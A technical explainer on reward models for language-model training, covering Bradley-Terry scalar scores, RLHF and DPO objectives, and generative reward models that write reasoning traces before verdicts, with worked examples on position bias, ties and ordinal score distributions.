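# Generative reward models that output distributions over reasoning traces

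## How reward models work and what the Bradley-Terry score assumes

A reward model scores or compares a language model's responses so that developers can train the language model, called the policy, on those judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an optimiser adjusts the policy until its answers score higher. The usual reward model is scalar, meaning it returns a single number, and a statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links that number to the human choices. A newer kind, the generative reward model, writes its judgment as text. It takes most of its training data, its tests and part of its mathematics from the scalar kind.

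### Why training needs a learned reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt the policy makes. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but no program can tell whether a summary is faithful and pleasant to read, and people are too slow to grade every attempt. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) noted that reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to give feedback on all of it. They instead fitted a reward function to a small number of human judgments and trained the policy against that function. In their experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, which took three to five seconds. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for each experiment,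 with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The team asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than scores in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning the reward function.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the recipe to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by labelers. Then they collected rankings of model outputs, trained a reward model on them, and optimised the policy against that reward model. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

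Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, two responses to it, and a label marking which response the annotator preferred ($y^+$) and which they rejected ($y^-$). The labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on their choices predicted them with 72.4% accuracy, about as well as another labeler would. Accuracy fell to 69.6% for labelers whose data was not used in training.

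### From a language model to a score

A language model turns a text into a vector at each token position, the hidden state, and its last layer turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. To build a scalar reward model, developers remove the last layer and attach one with a single output, the scalar head. In the usual design, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model reads the prompt and the response together and the head takes the hidden state at the final token:

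$$r_\theta(x,y) = w^\top h_\theta(x,y) + b$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ is that hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are the weights of the new layer, and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters that training adjusts. The reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters throughout, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

Nobody has labeled any response with the correct value of $r$, though, only with "better" or "worse". The Bradley-Terry model bridges that gap. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives, for two responses,

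$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}+e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a game. Training then looks for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimising the average of

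$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the human choice a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) = 0.69$, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is minus the probability given to the rejected response, which is $-0.31$ in the first case. Confident mistakes therefore change the parameters a lot, while pairs the model confidently ranks correctly hardly change them.

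Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 5.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so neither the probability nor the loss changes. The data determine the scores only up to a constant, so the zero point is a convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt. A score of 3 on one question and 2 on another therefore doesn't reliably show which answer is better. Multiplying the scores does change the probability. Doubling the original scores to 2.4 and 0.8 raises it to 0.83.

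Annotators can also rank several responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one training step prevented this overfitting. It also saved computation, since the model processes each response once and reuses its score in every pair that includes it.

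The Plackett-Luce model handles the ranking directly. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best of all $n$ responses, then the best of those left, and so on. If $y_{(1)}$ is the top response and $y_{(n)}$ the last,

$$P\big(y_{(1)} \succ \dots \succ y_{(n)} \mid x\big) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{r_\theta(x,y_{(j)})}}$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If we add a third response with score 0 to the example above, the response scoring 1.2 comes first with probability 0.57, and the one scoring 0.4 beats the one scoring 0 with probability 0.60. The whole order therefore has probability 0.34, compared with 0.17 for a random order. If annotators mark only their favourite, only the first of these probabilities is needed, and *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025)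 gives the model in this form. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proved that when the true reward is linear, fitting the full ranking and splitting it into pairs both converge on the true reward, and that the full ranking makes better use of large samples.

### What the score assumes

The first assumption is that one scale is enough. People judge answers on correctness, readability, length and more, and the scalar head has to combine all of these into one number. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer got 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it false, got 4.47. A longer version of the false answer got 4.66. Under Bradley-Terry, these scores give the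 correct answer about a 50% chance of beating the short false one, and the long false answer a 54% chance of beating the correct one. The score alone doesn't show that the extra points came from length.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preferences are transitive. If response A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, even if people prefer C when they compare the two directly. Annotators might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, perhaps because each comparison draws attention to a different quality. The best Bradley-Terry fit would then give all three the same score and predict 50% for every pair, missing a strong pattern in the data. Even without cycles, any two of the pairwise probabilities determine the third, because score differences add up. If A beats B with probability 0.69 and B beats C with probability 0.69, then A must beat C with probability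 0.83.

The third assumption is that the probability of preferring one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. A gap of 0.8 gives the higher-scored response a 69% chance of being preferred, whether the task is a poem or a proof and whether the annotator is careful or tired. The assumption also implies that annotators almost never err when the gap is large enough, but people sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

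Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, raise a separate concern about the amount of data. Statisticians first used the Bradley-Terry model to rank players who meet many times. The public chatbot leaderboard they cite also has many comparisons per competitor, with 130 models averaging more than 26,000 matches each. In reward modeling, each response typically appears in one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. The method works only because a neural network predicts scores from text features that many responses share, instead of estimating each score separately. Sun and colleagues prove a convergence rate for networks of this kind.

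They also argue that the Bradley-Terry form is optional, because finding the best response only requires a reward that ranks responses correctly. An ordinary classifier trained to tell preferred from rejected responses can supply one. The argument holds for choosing the best of several samples, but training a policy on average reward also depends on the spacing of the scores, which determines how much probability the policy should move from one response to another.

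Despite these assumptions, a Bradley-Terry reward model has several advantages. It scores each response in one forward pass, without generating tokens or comparing the response with others. Its loss is based on a proper likelihood and is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies of human choice, so researchers can use it both to fit the model and to check it on held-out pairs. The model also outputs a single number, which a reinforcement learning algorithm can use directly as the reward.

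### Training a policy against the score

The standard objective asks the policy $\pi$ for a high reward but charges it for moving away from the model it started as, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions over responses are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. The penalty is meant to limit reward overoptimization, the stage of training at which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that this happens because the policy's text grows less like the reward model's training data as the policy changes, so the reward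 model has to extrapolate.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and optimised policies against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. It followed $d(a - b\,d)$ under best-of-$n$ sampling and $d(a - b\log d)$ under reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and its data. In their runs, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

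More preference data helps, but the gain grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, D)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $D$ is the permitted divergence. When data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 40%. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

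Ouyang and colleagues optimised their policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, as in the version that *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) sets out:

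$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update makes responses with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely, and clipping limits the incentive to move far in one step. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 give advantages of 1, −1, −1 and 1. Subtracting the mean also cancels the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in the scores for each prompt.

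Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lays out, the objective above has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and $Z(x)$ cancels, because only differences count. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

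$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that DPO, with hardly any tuning, performs similarly to or better than PPO-based methods. DPO removes the scalar head but keeps every Bradley-Terry assumption.

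### Judging in words, and four benchmarks

A chat model can also judge without any special training. In LLM-as-a-judge, a large language model (LLM) is given a question, two answers and instructions for comparing them, and it names the winner in its reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) names scalability and explainability as the benefits and documents two biases. Most of the judges it examined favoured whichever answer came first, and judges could also wrongly prefer padded answers. The second bias varies by model. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges leaned towards longer answers, one leaned towards shorter ones, and one was nearly neutral.

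Judges of this kind often write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate reasoning steps, before giving a verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt lead large models to write such steps and improve their arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning.

Whether written judgments beat scalar scores is in dispute. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on benchmarks, while Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, find that on some reasoning tasks they typically win when both kinds start from the same base model. Much of the evidence is static accuracy, the rate of agreement with the labels on a fixed set of comparisons, and four benchmarks supply many of the figures:

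- *RewardBench*, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning; guessing gives 50%.
- RM-Bench measures whether a model notices small errors of substance when style misleads, and its "hard" score covers pairs in which the wrong answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one.
- PPE Correctness, from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, measures how well a model separates right from wrong answers that the same language model gave to questions from five checkable benchmarks in knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following.
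- *JudgeBench*, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), measures whether a judge can find the correct answer in 350 difficult pairs, each shown in both orders; contradictory verdicts count as wrong, so a judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%.

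## The formal setup: a joint distribution over traces and verdicts

A language model that judges in words samples each token from a probability distribution, so its judgment may change from run to run. Given the same question and the same two answers, it can criticize factual errors on one run and tone on the next, and name a different winner. A generative reward model is the probability distribution over all the judgments the language model might write, each made up of a critique and a winner.

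### The joint distribution and its marginal

For a prompt $x$ and one or more responses $y$, the model writes a reasoning trace $z$ and then a verdict $v$. The verdict comes last and depends on the trace, so the probability of the whole judgment has two factors:

$$p(z,v\mid x,y) = p(z\mid x,y)\;p(v\mid x,y,z)$$

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) uses this setup for pairs of responses. The model receives a prompt and two responses, generates a reasoning trace, and ends with a token that indicates the better response. The paper also trains an answer-only version, which outputs that token immediately. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares the same two designs.

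The trace factor is a long product, with one term for each of the trace's $T$ tokens:

$$p(z\mid x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(z_t\mid x,y,z_{<t})$$

Preference data contain verdicts but no traces, since nobody writes down the reasoning that the model ought to have produced. Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, therefore treat the trace as a latent variable, one that affects the outcome but never appears in the data. To find the probability that the model agrees with a label, add up the probabilities of all the judgments that end in that verdict:

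$$p(v\mid x,y)=\sum_z p(z,v\mid x,y)=\sum_z p(z\mid x,y)\,p(v\mid x,y,z)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x,y)}\big[p(v\mid x,y,z)\big]$$

The last form shows that this marginal verdict distribution is an average of the verdict distributions conditional on each trace, weighted by the trace's probability.

People use "the distribution" of a generative reward model for three different things:

- The trace distribution, $p(z\mid x,y)$, gives the probability of each line of reasoning before the model has written any.
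- The conditional verdict distribution, $p(v\mid x,y,z)$, gives the probability of each verdict after one particular trace. It is often close to 0 or 1, because the trace has usually settled the matter. In one example from Mahan and colleagues, the trace concludes that Assistant A's response is more suitable, and the verdict token only repeats this.
- The marginal verdict distribution, $p(v\mid x,y)$, gives the probability of each verdict over all the traces the model might write.

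A verdict token with probability 0.99 after one trace is a poor measure of the model's overall confidence, because another run might produce a different trace and an equally confident verdict for the other response.

Running the model once samples a trace, and the probability of a given trace is a product of token probabilities that the model already computes. Listing every trace to compute the marginal exactly is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{2500}$ strings of 500 tokens. Most have negligible probability, but the rest are still too many to list, since replacing one word with a synonym makes a new trace. Developers therefore estimate the marginal from samples.

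The same obstacle appears when the question runs backwards, from a verdict to the traces that probably led to it. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(z\mid x,y,v)=\frac{p(z\mid x,y)\,p(v\mid x,y,z)}{p(v\mid x,y)}$$

and the denominator is the marginal. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, point to this distribution as the reason why direct optimisation of the marginal is intractable.

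### An example with three kinds of trace

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of the tides. Response A is correct but dense, and response B is pleasant to read but contains an error. Suppose also that the model's traces fall into three kinds, with these invented probabilities:

| Kind of trace | Probability of this kind | Probability of verdict A after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the facts | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
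| Looks at readability | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Weighs both | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| All traces | 1.0 | | **0.63** |

The marginal probability of verdict A is 0.63, but its probability given the most likely kind of trace is 0.9. In Bradley-Terry terms, these probabilities correspond to score differences of 0.53 and 2.20, so someone who read only the most likely trace would think A's lead was about four times as large as it is. Greedy decoding can lead to this mistake because it takes the most probable token at every step and produces only one trace.

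Over 100 runs of the model, 63 end in verdict A on average, and six of those come from traces that cover only readability. Those six reach the correct verdict without identifying B's error. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that flawed critiques accompany 20–30% of correct verdicts in several generative reward models. Flawed reasoning often leads to the correct verdict because there are only two possible verdicts.

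An answer-only verdict from the same network need not equal 0.63 either, because asking for an immediate answer changes the prompt, and no rule of probability relates the results of the two prompts. Mahan and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with no further training, on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. The model agreed with 52.25% of the labels when it answered immediately, barely better than guessing, and with 67.75% when it reasoned first. The second figure also includes the benefit of a majority vote over 32 samples, so the traces may not account for the whole improvement.

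### One response, two or several

A pointwise model judges one response at a time. To compare two responses, it writes a separate trace for each, and the probability of the whole result is the product of the two joint distributions. The order of the responses can't influence the scores, because the model never sees them together. A pointwise model can also rate a single response, which a model that only picks winners cannot do. But because it writes each trace without seeing the other response, it may be strict about a flaw in one and overlook the same flaw in the other.

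Pairwise models read both responses at once, which matches the form of the training data and lets the model focus its trace on the differences. But the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of responses. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 pairs, or 56 readings if the model sees each pair in both orders, compared with eight readings for a pointwise model. In their survey, Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend pointwise models when each response needs its own score and pairwise models when relative quality matters more.

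Listwise models read the whole group of responses together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM to accept any number of responses and write a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each. They call the model pointwise because it scores each response separately, even though it reads them together. Lee and colleagues use a similar prompt, in which the model writes a rubric, evaluates each response against it, and then scores each from 0.0 to 10.0. The model reads the group once and applies the same criteria to every response. The scores also put the responses in order, so a single reading can't produce a cycle. The drawbacks are a longer input and the many orders in which the responses can be presented, which number 40,320 for eight responses.

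### What form the verdict takes

A choice between A and B is the simplest verdict to train, because it can be checked directly against the preference label. But the judge has to pick a winner even when the responses are equally good, and the verdict doesn't record how large the difference is. Adding an "Equal" option allows ties, but judges differ in how often they use it. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four language models compared news summaries with this option available. The share of "Equal" verdicts ranged from 0% to 26%, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

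Written scores rank any number of responses and can express how far apart the responses are, but the scores are coarse. If a model gives most decent answers a 7 or an 8, many pairs tie, and the policy can't learn from a tie which answer is better.

A yes/no token avoids most ties if developers read its probability instead of the word itself. In Feng and colleagues' design, the model first writes a trace about one response. A further turn then asks "Is this response good?", and the score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". The model doesn't have to generate the answer, so it can't produce a badly formatted one. Averaging over traces gives each response a marginal probability $\bar p(y)=\mathbb{E}_z[p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,z)]$, and the chance of preferring $y_1$ is

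$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{\bar p(y_1)}{\bar p(y_1)+\bar p(y_2)}$$

With averages of 0.8 and 0.4, the formula gives 0.67. It is the Bradley-Terry model with $\bar p$ as the strength, so the score is $\log\bar p$ and preferences cannot form cycles, just as in a scalar model. Because $\bar p$ cannot exceed 1, a response with an average of 0.5 loses with probability at most two thirds, however good the other response is.

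A filled-in rubric is a verdict in parts: the model marks each criterion and a rule combines the marks into a reward. This shows where a response lost points. The criteria may come from a person, as part of the input, or from the model, as the opening of the trace. In the second case the trace distribution splits again, into a probability for the criteria $c$ and a probability for the evaluation $e$ that follows:

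$$p(z\mid x,y)=p(c\mid x,y)\;p(e\mid x,y,c)$$

Poor criteria can undermine the judgment that follows. Liu, Xu and colleagues warn that a rubric that omits an important requirement can produce a misleading reward even when the feedback is fluent. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, with no written criteria, with its own criteria, and with criteria from GPT-4o that had already led to correct verdicts. Its accuracy on the hard chat questions in RewardBench was 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%, respectively. On instruction-following comparisons, it was 56.1%, 55.8% and 57.3%. The GPT-4o criteria were filtered using the correct labels, which a model judging new responses doesn't have, so these results show how much good criteria could help.

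### Position bias and cycles

When a model reads two responses together, one has to come first. Let $q(y_1,y_2)$ be the marginal probability that the first response shown wins. A model without position bias satisfies

$$q(y_1,y_2)+q(y_2,y_1)=1$$

Suppose that the correct explanation of the tides wins with probability 0.63 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. The other explanation then wins with probability 0.55 when it comes first, so the two first-position probabilities sum to 1.18 rather than 1. Whichever explanation comes first is more likely to win. Averaging over both orders gives the correct explanation a probability of 0.54, a much weaker preference than either 0.63 or the 0.9 from the likeliest trace.

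Zarei and colleagues measured how often this happens. Four language models wrote summaries of about the same length for 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and four judges compared every pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they contradicted themselves by choosing the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favoured position was the one next to the article, so a general rule such as "judges prefer the first answer" would not fit these results. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary both times on 52% of pairs when the article came before the summaries. When the article came after them, it chose the first summary both times on 7% of pairs and the second both times on 26%.

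Training as a reward model doesn't necessarily remove order bias. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several trained generative reward models with the responses in different orders. RRM-7B's accuracy changed by 46.2 percentage points on the instruction-following part of PPE, and RM-R1-7B's changed by 11.9 points on another instruction-following test. The paper's own model, which was trained with the order randomised, stayed stable.

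*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that rearranging a rubric can also change which candidate ranks first. Even with the least biased judge in the study, the top candidate changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. A pointwise model can therefore still be sensitive to the order of its rubric, even though it is unaffected by the order of the responses.

The usual defence is to average over the order as well as the trace. Liu, Wang and colleagues shuffle the responses before each sample, so the samples vary in both order and trace. Raychev and colleagues run the judge on both orders during policy training and discard the pair if the two verdicts cancel out. Running both orders takes twice as much compute as running one, and discarding pairs changes the data the policy learns from, since close pairs are more likely to be discarded.

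In Zarei and colleagues' basic comparison, letting judges abstain by answering "Equal" made their verdicts less consistent across orders in six of eight settings, because they often chose a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other. Having the option in the prompt also changed DeepSeek-V3.1's choices when it didn't use it. In the article-first layout, it answered "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its inconsistency rose from 53% to 70%.

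Written analysis reduced inconsistency most when judges could also abstain. In a version where judges assessed each criterion separately, writing an analysis before a forced choice lowered inconsistency in five of eight settings. When judges wrote an analysis and could also answer "Equal", inconsistency fell in all eight, by 44% to 65% compared with the same procedure without either addition. But much of the gain came from abstaining. Judges answered "Equal" in both orders on more than half of the comparisons and named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%. A policy can learn little from an "Equal" verdict. The study also had no human labels, so it measured consistency, not accuracy.

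Pairwise verdicts can also form cycles, but Zarei and colleagues found few. Among groups of three summaries for which a judge picked consistent winners in all three pairs, at most 1.7% formed a cycle. But only 117 to 365 of 800 groups met that condition, and the excluded groups may have contained the hard cases. For summaries this similar, position caused far more incoherence than intransitive preferences did.

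### Bradley-Terry as a special case

Ten responses to one prompt make 45 pairs. A pairwise generative model can assign any probability to each pair, so it has 45 free numbers. The Bradley-Terry model has nine, because it uses ten scores and adding the same constant to all of them changes no preference. Mahan and colleagues call their approach strictly more general because it assumes neither a separate reward for each response nor a fixed formula for preferences. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the log-odds of every verdict equal the difference between two scores. The extra freedom lets the model represent real cycles in human preference, but it also allows contradictions and position bias that a scalar model could not produce.

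*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves a different connection, which starts from scores instead of choices. Suppose the quality of each response is a random number, $S_1$ for the first and $S_2$ for the second, and the response with the higher draw wins. The proposition states that this is the Bradley-Terry model if the difference $S_1-S_2$ follows a logistic distribution with mean $\mu=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ and scale 1. The proof takes one line. With $F$ as the cumulative distribution of the difference,

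$$P(S_1>S_2)=1-F(0)=1-\frac{1}{1+e^{\mu}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The difference between two independent scores is logistic if both scores have Gumbel distributions, which are skewed bell shapes, with scale 1 and centres $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$. On this reading, a Bradley-Terry score is the centre of a noisy quality judgment, and the noise has the same shape and width for every response. The score distributions for a flawless proof and a divisive poem can therefore differ only in their centres.

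The paper's ordinal probabilistic reward model drops that restriction. It reads one response and takes the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "9" at the last position, rescaled to add up to 1, as a distribution over scores. The probability of a preference is then a finite sum:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sum_{s=2}^{9}p(s\mid x,y_1)\sum_{t=1}^{s-1}p(t\mid x,y_2)$$

Suppose the first response scores 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second scores 5, 6 or 7 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The first wins with probability 0.59, loses with probability 0.10 and ties with probability 0.31. The most likely score is 7 for both, a tie, but the average scores are 7.1 and 6.3. In the paper's experiments, using the most likely score instead of the average cut performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because of ties. The nine-point version also doesn't contain Bradley-Terry exactly,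 because it allows ties. The proposition applies to continuous scores, where ties have probability zero.

Score distributions can produce cyclic preferences. Let response A score 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B score 1, 6 or 8, and C score 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. All three average 5, so the cycle disappears when developers use each distribution's mean as the reward.

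Training maximises the probability that the preferred response wins. Moving a little probability $\epsilon$ from score $k$ to score $k+1$ for the preferred response raises this probability by $\epsilon\,p(k\mid x,y_2)$, which is never negative. Each pair therefore pushes the preferred response's score towards 9 and the rejected one's towards 1. This means the width of a distribution depends on the training objective as well as on how far people disagree, although the paper presents a wide distribution as a sign of uncertainty. An optional training stage, Region Flooding Tuning, ties the scale to quality labels, so that bad answers belong in 1–3, normal ones in 4–6 and good ones in 7–9. Calibration error over these bands was 26.7% for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, 10.6% after ordinal training and 5.2% with the labels. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points on PPE Correctness but fell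 on RewardBench at all four model sizes.

The 32-billion-parameter ordinal model averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 69.9% for DeepSeek-GRM-27B, but the two had different base models and training data. A closer comparison kept the base model and replaced the ordinal loss with Bradley-Terry. This lowered accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1%, so the full score distribution helped slightly.

The ordinal model computes its distribution over scores in a single forward pass, without writing a trace. This takes little compute, but if the distribution has peaks at 3 and 8, no text explains either one. A trace-writing model that ends in a score also has a distribution over scores, obtained by averaging $p(s\mid x,y,z)$ over traces, and a reader can look up which reasons led to the 3 and which to the 8. When comparing two responses, the ordinal model treats their scores as independent. When a listwise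 model scores both responses after one shared trace, a strict set of criteria can lower both scores without changing the ranking.

Hybrid models write a trace and then use a scalar head to score the response. One example is LatentRM, by Lee and colleagues. In their experiments, a scalar head that took the trace as input ranked responses more accurately than the model's written scores did. The table compares the four designs, where $r$ is the output of a scalar head.

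| | Scalar | Answer-only | Trace-writing | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A number | A verdict | A trace, then a verdict | A trace, then a number |
| Probability of preferring $y_1$ | $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$ | Read from the verdict token, or computed from two score distributions | Average of the verdict probability over traces | Average over traces of $\sigma(r(x,y_1,z)-r(x,y_2,z))$, if both responses share a trace |
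| Work per judgment | One forward pass | One forward pass | One pass for each token written | One pass for each token written, plus scoring |
| Repeated runs | Same result | Same token probabilities | Vary with the trace | Vary with the trace |
| Ties | Very rare | Rare if developers use the probabilities | Common with whole-number scores | Very rare |
| Response-order bias | None when it reads one response at a time | Possible when it reads several | Possible when it reads several | Possible when it reads several |
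| Readable reasons | No | No | Yes, though they may be flawed | Yes, but the number may not follow from them |
| Example | InstructGPT's reward model | The ordinal probabilistic reward model | DeepSeek-GRM | LatentRM |

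## Supervised training on verdicts and written traces

A preference pair records which response was preferred but not why, so supervised training can fit the verdict directly but needs another source for the traces. Developers have taken traces from stronger models, from models given the label in their prompt, and from the model being trained. The source affects what the trained model writes before its verdict and whether that writing helps it judge.

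### Training on the verdict alone

The cheapest recipe needs only labels. Mahan and colleagues train their answer-only model to predict the label $v^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}=-\log p_\theta(v^*\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) did the same for single solutions to mathematics problems. The model answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and training raises the probability of "Yes" after correct solutions and of "No" after incorrect ones.

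This loss is similar to the Bradley-Terry loss. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token. If only the tokens A and B are possible, the probability of A is $\sigma(\ell_A-\ell_B)$, where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are their logits. Fitting the verdict is then Bradley-Terry training with two logits in place of two scores, except that each logit depends on both responses. The difference $\ell_A-\ell_B$ is also the log-odds of verdict A and can serve as a reward for a policy.

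Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, add label smoothing, which moves a small share $\epsilon$ of the target probability to the wrong token. If $d$ is the logit of the correct token minus that of the wrong one, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}=-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(d)-\epsilon\log\sigma(-d)=-\log\sigma(d)+\epsilon d$$

because $\log\sigma(-d)=\log\sigma(d)-d$. Without the extra term, the loss on a pair keeps falling as $d$ grows, so training favours ever more confident verdicts. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the value in GRAM, the loss is lowest when the correct token has probability 0.9, at $d=2.2$.

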